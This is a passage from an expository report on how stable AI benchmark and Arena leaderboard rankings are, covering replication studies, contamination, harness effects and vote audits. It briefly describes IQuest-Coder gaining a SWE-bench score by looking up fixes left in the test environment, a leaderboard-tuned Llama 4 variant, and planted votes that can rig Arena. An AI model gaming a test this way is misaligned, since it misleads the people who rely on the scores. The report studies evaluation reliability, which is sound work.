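To measure how much of the theoretically possible damage from reuse had occurred, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, rebuilt two of the most heavily used image benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures. They followed the original procedures. For ImageNet, they took photographs from the same website, uploaded in a similar period, and paid workers to select the ones that showed the named object. They then ran a decade's worth of models on the new images, 10,000 for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10.

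Every model did worse. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The order barely moved, as a few of the ImageNet models show:

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original place | New place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
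| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

The newest models lost the least accuracy on the new test. If years of tuning on the old test had caused the fall, they should have lost the most, since their designers had the most scores to learn from. On ImageNet the new accuracy was roughly 1.11 times the old one minus 20.2 points, so two models at 70% and 80% would score about 57.5% and 68.6%, which widens the gap between them from 10 points to about 11. On CIFAR-10 the multiplier was 1.69. Recht and colleagues concede that they could not rule out overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy by the same amount.

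"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" suggests that models scored lower on its new images because those images were harder. To test this, the researchers built three ImageNet test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled photographs. Average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original benchmark when they chose the images that the most workers had picked as showing the object, and 11.8 points lower when they matched how often workers had picked the original images. This 14-point gap is about as wide as the range among all the neural networks tested, apart from AlexNet and a few models of similar accuracy. An ImageNet score therefore depends heavily on how the images are chosen.

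Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of why the order survived, without claiming that it is the true explanation. Each model has a single skill level s, and the difficulty of the images follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The expected accuracy is then

Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take two models with skills of 2 and 1.5, and let σ be 1. On images of average difficulty 0 they score 92% and 86%. On images of difficulty 1 they score 76% and 64%. Both scores fall and the gap doubles, but the better model stays ahead, and it would do so at any difficulty.

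This depends on each model having only one skill. If one model were better at animals and another at vehicles, a new mix of pictures could reverse their ranking. Assuming a single skill is riskier for language models, which answer questions on everything from law to programming. Even on ImageNet, the pattern was weaker among the better models. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) found that accuracy under the old labels was closely related to accuracy under corrected labels in the weaker half of the models, but less closely in the stronger half.

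*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined whether findings from image benchmarks hold more widely, using 120 Kaggle competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. Kaggle splits each test into a public part, which produces the live scores, and a private part, which decides the winner, so the study needed no new data. Among the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, public and private scores agreed closely in all but one, where the split had not been properly random. When only the top tenth of submissions were compared, two more competitions showed notable differences. One had test data from just seven people, and the other had a public test of 90 examples. In the other competitions, the differences were typically under one percentage point.

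In the four largest competitions, the top submissions showed more deviation than the rest, and each team's first attempt showed the least, a pattern consistent with mild overfitting. Kaggle contestants also had good reason not to chase the public score because they knew a second test was coming, whereas a company that wants to top a public AI leaderboard usually doesn't face one.

For *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset that matches ImageNet only in its scale and number of classes, according to *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems). They trained six well-known neural network designs from scratch on the new data. The designs ranked exactly as they had on ImageNet, and the relative improvements from one to the next were similar.

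This is good evidence that engineers had found better designs, not just ones that suited ImageNet. It is weaker evidence about rankings of finished models, which AI leaderboards produce, because each design was retrained on the new dataset. The six designs also came from successive years, so guessing that newer designs would do better would have predicted much of the order.

Language models may also have seen a benchmark's problems during training, which is called contamination. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) tested for this with GSM1k, a new set of word problems written to match the style and difficulty of GSM8K, a popular benchmark. Some families of models did worse on the new problems, a sign that they had partly memorised the old ones. The strongest models of the time did about as well on both.

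*Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* (2026) compares 21 speech recognition models on 50 languages and tests whether their order holds when the test set is redrawn 5,000 times from the existing recordings. When only the speakers changed, 201 of the 210 pairs of models kept their order in at least 97.5% of the draws. When the languages changed too, 183 did. The pairs that fell short were never more than four places apart in the ranking. Redrawing old recordings cannot reveal contamination or a badly chosen source, so these figures are probably a best case.

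### Giving every model the same practice

Some researchers now suspect that preparation distorts comparisons of language models more than test reuse does. A developer can avoid contamination by leaving out the benchmark's own questions, but still train a model on thousands of other multiple-choice questions. The model will then be used to the format, while a rival may not be. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" and argue that it may explain why one family of models appears better than another.

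In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) propose giving every model the same training before a test, and they tried this on 61 open models and 24 benchmarks. For each benchmark, they trained every model for five passes over the same set of up to 50,000 examples. They repeated this at three learning rates, kept the version of each model that did best on separate validation questions, and ran it on the test. For comparison, they also ranked the models without this additional training.

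The average Kendall coefficient between rankings from different benchmarks rose from 0.52 without practice to 0.76 with it, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. If ties are ignored, this means two benchmarks on average put about 76% of model pairs in the same order before practice and 88% after. NQ-Open, a question-answering benchmark, went from 0.23 to 0.74.

One of the sceptics' predictions is that tests of the same property agree no better than tests of different properties. Before practice, this was true of mathematics, where the two benchmarks agreed less with each other (0.55) than with tests of common sense (0.64). After practice, they agreed more with each other (0.84) than with any other category (0.77 at most). Language understanding did not become distinct from other categories in this way. Its benchmarks agreed with one another (0.75) about as well as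 they did with tests of common sense and question answering.

Model size, rather than equal practice, may explain some of this agreement. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and larger models usually learn more from the same practice. If each benchmark mostly ranks the models by size, the rankings will agree whatever the benchmarks test. In another summary of the work, Zhang and colleagues report near-perfect agreement even within a single family of models, but models in a family differ mainly in size. The team also dropped six benchmarks that behaved oddly under training, for instance because more than a fifth of the models failed to improve. Equal practice may work worst on those benchmarks.

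However, the models still differed after the practice. Zhang and colleagues could forecast how models without chat training would rank afterwards from how well those models had predicted ordinary text before any practice. The practice seems to have brought out a difference that already existed.

Many benchmarks have no practice set, and the choice of practice can itself change the result. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, trained one model on 1,000 examples from each of several collections, and its score on a mathematics test varied by more than 16 points. Their alternative, published in March 2026, needs one question with its answer and works in two stages:

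1. The model practises on the single answered question, with a reward for getting it right, until it has learned the format.
2. It then attempts the benchmark questions many times without seeing the answers. The method treats the model's most common answer to each question as correct and rewards the model for giving it.

Under this method, changing the first question changed scores by less than one point. The second stage trains on the test questions, so Wang and Heckel also trained models on one half of a benchmark and tested them on the other. Scores on the two halves agreed almost perfectly. The method would still reward a model for a mistake it makes every time, so it can only bring out answers the model already tends to give.

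The experiment compared basic versions of Qwen2.5-Math with versions that developers had trained further for reasoning. In the published results for the 7-billion-parameter models, the reasoning versions led by 27 points on average. After equal practice, that lead almost disappeared, and the basic version beat several of the models trained from it. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on the output of a stronger model, stayed ahead. Practice therefore removed the apparent gains from some training methods but not all, which is more useful to know than the original ranking.

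A ranking of models by potential is more useful to some readers than others. A hospital that plans to train an open model on its own records should want to know which model will be best after training. Someone who types questions into a chatbot uses the model as it is, so a ranking by potential doesn't help them. Rankings with and without additional training can differ widely. On one question-answering test, the chat version of Qwen2.5-14B ranked 24th of 61 without it and fourth with it.

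Zhang and colleagues accept this, and recommend the ordinary test for models that are ready to use. Outsiders also often cannot retrain closed models, so the method cannot be applied to many of the models that public leaderboards rank. It would be a poor way to rank models on honesty or caution, because retraining could change the tendency that the evaluator wants to measure.

### The same questions with different software

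Some experiments leave both the model and the subject matter alone and change only how someone asks or marks the questions. Evaluators often treat wording as random noise that will average out over a long test. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, a paper first circulated in September 2025, argue that it does not. They write a model's result on question i as

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

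Here θᵢ is how well the model can do on the question and εᵢ is random error. The other terms are systematic shifts caused by the wording (x), settings such as temperature (h), and the surrounding context, such as standing instructions (c).

A benchmark usually has one wording for each question. Suppose its writers like long introductions, and these lower one model's score by three points and its rival's by one. A longer test in the same style would reduce the random error but not the two-point difference this creates between the models. The evaluator would have to test several wordings of each question to detect it. Jo and Wilson analysed benchmark results under several theories of what capability is, and found that reported performance can depend strongly on which theory the evaluator assumes.

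Marking errors can also change the ranking. The company Hugging Face included a mathematics test called MATH-Hard in its Open LLM Leaderboard. In February 2025 it found that its software had rejected correct answers because of their format. It rescored 3,751 submissions, according to *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*, and the average MATH-Hard result rose by 4.66 points. Some models gained more than others, so the top 20 on that test changed substantially, and some models moved more than 200 places on the overall leaderboard.

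The list is so crowded that a small change in score can move a model 200 places or more. Still, anyone who used the old ranking to compare mathematical skill was partly comparing how the models formatted their answers. Hugging Face could correct the mistake because it could rescore the old submissions.

The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* summarises Epoch AI's measurements of how several other choices affect scores. Popular testing libraries run GPQA Diamond with different prompts and with temperatures of 0, 0.5 or 1. The same model scored between 74% and 80% depending on the configuration.

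The differences were larger on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real bugs in software projects. The model works as an agent, using tools provided by a harness that also limits how it may use them. Changing only the harness changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. If two developers each use their own harness, a ten-point lead may be due entirely to the difference between the harnesses.

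Failures in the test environment can have similar effects. OpenAI could run only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench problems when it tested its models o3 and o4-mini. A model that solved 70% of those 477 could have scored anywhere from 67% to 71% on the full set. Another model, IQuest-Coder, beat much larger models because the test environment still contained the projects' later history, and the model looked up the fixes that programmers had already made.

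An open model's score can also depend on the provider, since many companies run the same model on their own servers. Epoch AI tested GLM-4.6 on GPQA Diamond through 15 providers. It scored around 80% with the best and below 40% with the worst. Some providers cut answers short, returned empty ones or ignored the evaluator's settings. Newer models tended to fare worse than established ones, so results are least dependable just after a release, when most people are looking at them.

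Harness effects persist in newer models than the ones in those tests. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out unfamiliar interactive environments that people can solve. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% in a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its working context.

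The 99.9% is the better guide to Astra's capability, but ranking Astra against other companies' models requires the 62.7%, which the foundation treats as the like-for-like figure. Rivals might also score higher with a harness built around their own features. Even the standard harness is not perfectly neutral, because any fixed set of tools will suit some models better than others.

### Scores, order and gaps

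The changes in these experiments affected scores, order and gaps differently:

| What changed | Scores | Order | Gaps between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New images from the same sources | Fell by 3 to 15 points | Nearly the same | Grew, slightly on ImageNet and by more on CIFAR-10 |
| The private half of a Kaggle test | Usually within a point | Uncertain among the leaders | Nearly the same |
| A very different image dataset, with retraining | Not comparable | Identical for six designs | Similar relative gains |
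| Equal practice | Rose most for unprepared models | Changed, then agreed better across tests | Mostly closed between basic and reasoning versions |
| Corrected marking | Rose by 4.66 points on average | Changed substantially in the top 20 | Changed unevenly |
| A different harness | Moved by up to 15 points on SWE-bench Verified and 37 on ARC-AGI-3 | Unsafe if rivals use different harnesses | Often smaller than the effect of the harness |
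| A different provider | Ranged from about 80% to below 40% | Unsafe if some models have worse providers | Often smaller than the effect of the provider |

Model rankings were most stable when every model was tested under the same new conditions and the models differed mainly in one skill. They were least stable when a change helped some models more than others, as correcting the grading did. A published score means little unless the harness and test version are reported with it.

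Most of the evidence that rankings stay stable also comes from models that differed widely in accuracy or size. The ImageNet models in Recht's study ranged from 21% to 83% in accuracy. The largest language model in the train-before-test experiment had 200 times as many parameters as the smallest, and all 61 were open models well below the frontier.

Whether two models keep their order when the test changes depends largely on how far apart their scores are. Suppose that a change of test shifts each model's score by a random amount with a standard deviation of one point, on top of any shift they all share. Two models five points apart would then swap places about once in 5,000 repeats. Two models 0.4 points apart, like PNASNet and NASNet on the original ImageNet, would swap 39% of the time. The order of the top few models can therefore be close to random even when the list as a whole is stable,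 which matters to people who use a leaderboard to choose between the leading models.

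## Audits of leaderboards that rank models by users' votes

Arena's visitors bring new questions every day, so developers have no fixed set to memorise. Its ranking depends on who votes, which models the site shows them and how it turns their votes into ratings. Researchers have found weaknesses in all three, though some affect only the order of closely matched models.

### From votes to ratings

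University researchers opened the site in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena, and its operators later renamed it LMArena and then Arena. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that each blind comparison, or "battle", can run over several messages. The visitor then votes for one of the two models, for a tie, or for "both are bad", and the site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

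The site discards conversations that mention a model or its maker by name. By January 2024, about 90,000 users had cast roughly 240,000 votes on more than 50 models.

A simple win rate would flatter a model that mostly met weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each model i a strength θᵢ and sets the probability that i beats j at

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

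The software looks for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. It then converts them to Arena's published ratings, for which the formula becomes

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

where Δ is i's rating minus j's. For a 100-point gap this gives 1 / (1 + 10^−0.25), or 64%. The calculation counts a tie as half a win for each side.

| Rating gap | Expected win rate of the higher-rated model |
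|---|---|
| 7 points | 51% |
| 20 points | 53% |
| 100 points | 64% |
| 200 points | 76% |
| 400 points | 91% |

Gemini 4 Carbon's seven-point lead over Gemini 4 Argon in November 2026 therefore amounts to about 51 wins in 100 battles.

Only the differences between ratings are meaningful, because adding 500 points to every rating would leave all the predictions unchanged. Arena's software therefore sets the scale by fixing one older model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 points.

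### What the formula assumes

The formula gives every model a single score. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, each gap is 100 points, so A is 200 points above C and should beat it 76% of the time, even if users have never compared the two. This greatly reduces the number of votes needed, but it works only if quality is a single quantity.

Chiang and colleagues' own data give reason for doubt, because they show that the published gap between two models depends on what visitors ask about. They sampled 30 questions from each of several topics and had GPT-4 Turbo judge the answers of GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on programming games in Python but only 53% on film recommendations. These win rates correspond to rating gaps of nearly 590 points and 23 points. Thirty questions give only a rough estimate, but chance is unlikely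 to explain a difference this large.

Chiang and colleagues point out that their confidence intervals stay valid even when the Bradley-Terry formula is wrong. In that case, the intervals describe the best summary of the votes that places all models on a single scale, but they do not measure whether a single scale is adequate.

The formula also assumes that the votes are a fair sample of each model's battles, that conditions stay the same, and that a chain of battles connects every model to every other.

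### Private variants and published scores

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined whether Arena met these assumptions. They combined records of two million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its models on Arena. They began the study after noticing that one of those models appeared in few battles.

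"The Leaderboard Illusion" estimates how many models developers were testing in private on Arena. It draws on about 5,800 battles collected from the site between January and March 2025, in which the anonymous models were asked who had made them. A model can answer wrongly, so the counts are estimates. The paper attributes 27 private variants to Meta in the run-up to its release of Llama 4, ten to Google, and none to academic laboratories. Arena did not require developers to make every variant public, so a developer could test many and release only the one that scored best.

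This raises the published score even if all the variants are equally good. Each measured rating is the true rating plus some luck, and the chance that luck works against all ten of ten variants is only 1 in 1,024. If the luck follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of N measured ratings lies on average c × σ above the true rating, where c depends only on N. A margin of error of ±20 points corresponds to a σ of about 10 points, which gives these gains:

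| Variants tested | c | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 points |
| 27 | 2.0 | 20 points |

Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B on the live site, and the copies received ratings of 1069 and 1052. Each rating had a margin of about 21 points, so chance easily explains the 17-point gap, yet four other models ranked between the two copies. They also entered two different release candidates of the larger Aya Vision 32B, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. That 38-point gap is more than twice its standard error.

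The two trials illustrate different kinds of gain. A gain from luck fades if the site keeps collecting votes on the released model, because new votes will pull its rating back towards the true value. A gain from a real difference between versions lasts, because voters keep preferring the chosen version. Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain from choosing among versions that differ, but they give conflicting figures of about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another.

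Arena replied that its policy stops developers from simply reporting their highest test score, because it publishes a score only for the model they release. The programmer Simon Willison, who quotes the reply, objects that it ignores the effect of selection, because developers can still test dozens of models and quietly withdraw all but the best. The reply reasonably addresses the problem that a model may score highest by luck, provided that the published score rests largely on votes cast after the developer chose that model. It does not address the complaint that some developers could choose among 27 versions while others entered one. Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every variant's score permanently and to limit how many variants each developer can test at once, for instance to three.

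Llama 4 Maverick became the best-known case. Surge AI, which sells human-labelled data, says that Meta tuned a version of Maverick for the leaderboard. When asked what time it was, this version gave several bulleted options with bold text and emojis but never answered. Singh and colleagues cite press coverage of Maverick when they warn that the version on the leaderboard may not be the one the public can use. When the two differ, the rating can accurately record the votes and still mislead anyone who downloads the model.

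### Unequal exposure

Arena also shows some models far more often than others. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of all battles, compared with at most 3.3% for a model from Reka, a smaller company. Singh and colleagues estimate that over the whole period Google received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, received 29.7% between them.

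LMArena explains in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. This is sensible for a free chat service, but it differs from the rule in the site's founding paper, which favours the pairs whose next vote would reduce uncertainty most. Under that rule, a pair with 100 votes would be shown about 31 times as often as an equally variable pair with 1,000.

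Extra votes narrow the margin of error on a model's rating but do not in themselves raise the rating. They also give the developer more of the visitors' questions to learn from, and some of those questions recur. Of the questions Cohere received through Arena in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

To test how much training on Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model, varying only the share of Arena data in the training mix. They compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena's users, with GPT-4o as the judge. They also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects.

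| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Singh and colleagues interpret this as a sign of overfitting to Arena. The same result would also be expected if the training had made the model better at answering the questions people ask in a chat, which a multiple-choice exam hardly tests. Either way, a developer with more Arena data can rank higher without improving on academic questions.

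Singh and colleagues also found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 models, though it had listed only 47 as retired. These included 88% of open-weight models and 80% of proprietary ones. After Arena stops showing a model, its rating reflects only the questions users asked while it was shown. The share of questions in Russian, for example, rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, so a model that was good at Russian but that Arena stopped showing early would have had little chance to benefit.

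In a simulation with four models, Singh and colleagues shifted the battles from one kind of task to another halfway through. When they withdrew one model at that point, the ranking came out in a different order than when all four stayed. They had given the models very uneven skills, so the simulation shows that retirements can distort a ranking, but not how much they have distorted Arena's. In the extreme case, if two groups of models had no battles between them, no number of votes within the groups could reveal which group was stronger.

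### How few votes decide first place

Even with fair sampling, the top of the list may rest on very few votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, asked how many votes someone would have to delete to change the leader. One released dataset from Arena contains 57,477 votes, so testing every possible pair of deletions would mean recalculating the ratings 1.65 billion times. They used a shortcut:

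1. Calculate the ratings from all the votes and pick two closely ranked models.
2. Estimate how much deleting each single vote would change the gap between them.
3. Delete the votes whose removal should do most to close the gap.
4. Recalculate the ratings without those votes and check whether the order has changed.

The last step confirms every reported change in order. But the estimates consider each vote separately, so the method can miss groups of votes that matter only together, and a ranking that passes the audit may still be fragile.

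Deleting two votes was enough to change the leader. In both, the runner-up, a version of GPT-4, had lost to a much weaker model. Unexpected results like these move a rating more than expected ones do, and removing them lifted the runner-up past another version of GPT-4. Other datasets needed more deletions:

| Dataset | Deletions that change first place | Share of all results |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, general chat | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
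| American professional basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Arena, questions about images | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Arena, web development | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Arena, answers based on web search | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human judges | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

MT-bench uses 80 prepared questions on subjects such as mathematics and reasoning, and most of its judges were graduate students. Huang and colleagues suggest that careful questions and skilled judges made its leader harder to displace. But MT-bench also compared only six models, and a wide gap between the top two would make the leader harder to displace as well. When Huang and colleagues removed all battles involving Arena's runner-up, they had to delete 38 more to change the leader, and 63 more when they removed the models in second to fifth place. The basketball result supports the same explanation, since the best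 teams are closely matched too.

Deleting two votes changes the leader only if they are the right two. When Huang and colleagues deleted a random 1% of the general chat votes, or about 575, the leader kept its place in 77 of 100 trials. In every other dataset, the leader kept its place in all trials. When they used a ranking that treats models as tied if their confidence intervals overlap, changing the group in first place took 29 deletions in the general chat data, still only about 0.05% of the votes.

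A ranking can be stable overall even if its first place is fragile. If the top two models in a list of 50 swap places, Spearman's rank correlation between the old and new lists is 0.9999. A press release announcing the new leader would be wrong, but a chart of how models improve over several years would look the same. Close neighbours lower down can swap just as easily. Deleting a single vote moved one model out of the top ten, and deleting another moved one out of the top 20. Swapping the models in third and sixth place took 29 deletions.

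### Voters who became harder to please

Ratings could also drift because the voters change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu tested this in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (November 2026), using Arena's public log for May 2023 to August 2024. They kept only battles in which neither model could have changed, because each was either a dated version published by its developer or a model with fixed, public weights. That left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models.

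They compared each pair only with itself at other times, so the arrival of better models could not alter the result directly. The table gives the change per month in percentage points:

| Outcome | Whole period | January to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| "Both are bad" | +1.71 | +1.91 |
| One answer wins | −1.62 | −1.96 |
| Tie | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Stronger model's share of decisive votes | +0.13 | 0.00 |

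On average, 17.1% of the votes were "both are bad", so a rise of 1.71 percentage points a month is large. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in mid-to-late 2023 and at least 50 in 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose for every pair, and the overall share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

Voters' choices between two answers changed much less. The stronger model won about two-thirds of the decisive votes at both the start and end of 2024, and the 95% interval for the total change over the year was −1.9 to +1.9 points. In the first months of the record, before 2024, when there were few voters and few models, the stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points. The evidence for stable choices therefore comes mainly from 2024, which supplied 92% of the votes.

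Harder questions or changes to the website could also have produced more "both are bad" votes. Chen and colleagues controlled for the questions' language and difficulty, whether they involved coding or mathematics, and 56 changes to the voting page. When they repeated the analysis on easy English questions alone, the rise was still 1.30 points a month. Across 28 versions of the analysis, the estimated rise stayed between 0.97 and 2.61 points a month.

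The next analysis examined whether existing voters had changed their standards or harsher voters had joined. The log identifies voters by a code derived from their network address, so one code may cover more than one person.

- Among 24,508 voters seen over at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month when the analysis compared each voter with themselves.
- When the same voter judged the same pair of models again more than a month later, the rise was 2.30 points a month, though only 11,642 votes could be used.
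- Comparing only first votes, people who joined a month later were 1.25 points more likely to reject both answers of the same pair.

So existing voters became harsher, and newcomers arrived with higher standards. Meeting a strong model in one battle did not make a voter harsher in the next, which suggests that standards rise gradually. The log doesn't show whether voters demanded more or checked answers more closely. It also doesn't include the text of the questions, which may have become harder in ways that the difficulty labels miss.

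A developer that tracked only its own model could easily mistake this drift for a decline. Of 18 unchanged models with enough votes, 17 appeared to get significantly worse. Chen and colleagues corrected for the drift by using the other models as frozen references. These versions never change, so shifts in their results reflect changes in the measurement. Suppose voters reject both answers in 15% of a model's battles in January and 23% in June, while the rate for pairs without that model rises by seven points. Subtracting the seven points leaves a rise of one point that may be specific to the model. This correction cut the average trend across the 18 models from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

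The correction removes any change that affects all the models alike, whether it comes from voters, questions or the website. It is therefore useful even if Chen and colleagues are wrong that voters are the cause, but its success does not prove that they are right.

The drift can also affect ratings. In their own ratings, Chen and colleagues count a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each model. Suppose the stronger model always wins two-thirds of the decisive votes, meaning those that pick a winner. If 70% of votes are decisive, it leads by 83 points. If voters become harsher and only 56% are decisive, its lead shrinks to 66 points, although nobody has changed their mind about which model is better. The two models keep their order, but a reader would wrongly conclude that the weaker one was catching up.

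Across the site, voters rejected both answers about as often in August 2024 (20.6%) as in May 2023 (19.4%), even though the later models would be expected to score about 78% against the earlier ones. The log ends in August 2024, so it is unknown whether voters' standards have kept rising with the models since then.

### Where reputation could enter a blind vote

Blind voting should keep a famous name from swaying voters, unless they can guess which model wrote an answer. Yangsibo Huang and colleagues found in 2025 that attackers can accurately identify the model and then vote for or against it. They also report a calculation by Rui Min and colleagues that a few hundred planted votes among 1.7 million could change the top places. Arena uses automated checks against bots and limits the votes from each network address.

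Such checks miss some abuse. Chiang and colleagues tested a method for spotting abnormal voters. At its stricter setting, it caught 13 of 25 abnormal voters and wrongly flagged one of 25 normal ones. None of these studies measured how often ordinary visitors recognise a model's style and favour that model because of it.

Style can also win votes when voters don't know which model wrote the answer. Surge AI checked 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them, arguing that voters reward answers that look impressive over answers that are correct. The company has a commercial interest in doubting unpaid voters. In the founding paper, graduate students fact-checked a sample of 160 battles, and each disagreed with the voters in only 17% to 27% of cases. But that sample matched GPT-4 Turbo against clearly weaker models, where agreement should be easier than between close rivals. The voters also preferred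 GPT-4 Turbo to Llama 2 13B 81% of the time, compared with 87% and 89% for the students. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the extra disagreement to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

Analysts can estimate the effect of style by adding it to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ + γ(Lᵢ − Lⱼ)))

Here L is the length of an answer, or the amount of bold text or bullet points in it, and γ measures how strongly voters respond to it. The strength θ then measures how each model would compare with the others if all their answers had the same style. The adjustment can go too far because it treats useful detail the same as padding.

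Reputation can affect rankings more easily through the site's policies, since a company that is already prominent may get more private tests and more battles. Singh and colleagues found that providers with more models and more battles tended to have higher top scores. This does not establish that access produced the scores, because successful laboratories also build more models, and Arena says it deliberately shows the best models more often.

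The ranking also reflects the interests of whoever chooses to vote. Chiang and colleagues expected voters to be mostly hobbyists and researchers, and in Chen and colleagues' data the most active 1% of voters cast 22% of the votes. In a released sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions were about *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. Arena also limits questions to 12,000 characters, so a law firm will learn little from the ranking about how well models read long contracts.

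## Records of which benchmarks are used, by whom and for how long

A company that releases a model chooses which of several hundred benchmarks to mention in its announcement. If fashion drives those choices, benchmarks should be adopted and dropped without settling any question. We can check part of this against records of use, although they show which benchmarks people chose more clearly than why.

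### What developers put in their announcements

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, examined 139 model releases from 2025 by 11 developers, including OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek. They recorded every benchmark mentioned in each release's main announcement and found 231. Of these, 146 (63.2%) appeared in announcements from only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release.

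Readers can compare two announcements on a benchmark only if both include it. The most popular benchmark, a set of competition mathematics problems called AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements analysed, so readers can use it to compare just over a fifth of all possible pairs. The tenth most popular, a translated version of the academic test MMLU called MMMLU, appeared in 24.5%, which covers about 6% of pairs.

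Developers also disagreed about what the tests measure. LiveCodeBench was the third most popular benchmark. Its creators describe it as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning. xAI listed it under coding in one release and "Cost-efficient Intelligence" in another, and Alibaba variously used it as evidence of instruction following, "post-training" and skill with text. A reader who collected "reasoning" scores from these announcements would be mixing different tests.

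Some of this fragmentation has ordinary causes. The 231 benchmarks include tests for images and audio as well as text, and nobody would expect a speech model and a coding model to share them. More than a quarter (28.1%) came out in 2025, so other developers had little time to adopt them. A one-year sample also cannot show how long a benchmark stays in use. Baack and colleagues left out model cards, the technical documents that accompany many releases, and companies run more tests than they advertise. The omission of model cards matters most for safety, because developers usually report results on bias, harm and security there, and none of the 231 benchmarks tested for these.

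The records show developers making more of their own tests. For benchmarks published in 2025, 49.3% of the creators worked in industry and 33.0% in academia, compared with 43.9% and 39.0% for all the benchmarks in the sample. Developers had wholly or partly created 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' scores. OpenAI alone highlighted ten of its own. A company may build a test because it wants to improve at something that no existing test covers, or because it expects to do well on it. Readers cannot tell which from the announcements, but they cannot compare a company's models with its competitors' on a test that only that company uses.

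### What the popular tests claim to measure

Agreeing on a few tests would help only if it were clear what those tests measured. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 articles on language-model benchmarks from leading conferences to see how well the articles supported their claims about what the benchmarks measured. They warn that weak links between a task and the ability it is meant to measure can lead to unsupported scientific claims and misdirected research, and they provide a checklist for benchmark designers.

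Baack and colleagues closely examined five popular tests of general knowledge and reasoning: GPQA Diamond, MMMU, MMLU-Pro, MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam. Nearly three quarters of the announcements included at least one of the top tests in this category. All five distinguish knowledge from reasoning, but none defines the difference. They mostly imply that reasoning means making logical inferences.

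GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam also use questions meant to be impossible for people to answer by searching the web. But a question can be hard to look up without requiring reasoning. If a fact appears only in one obscure thesis, people will struggle to find it, but a model trained on that thesis could recall it.

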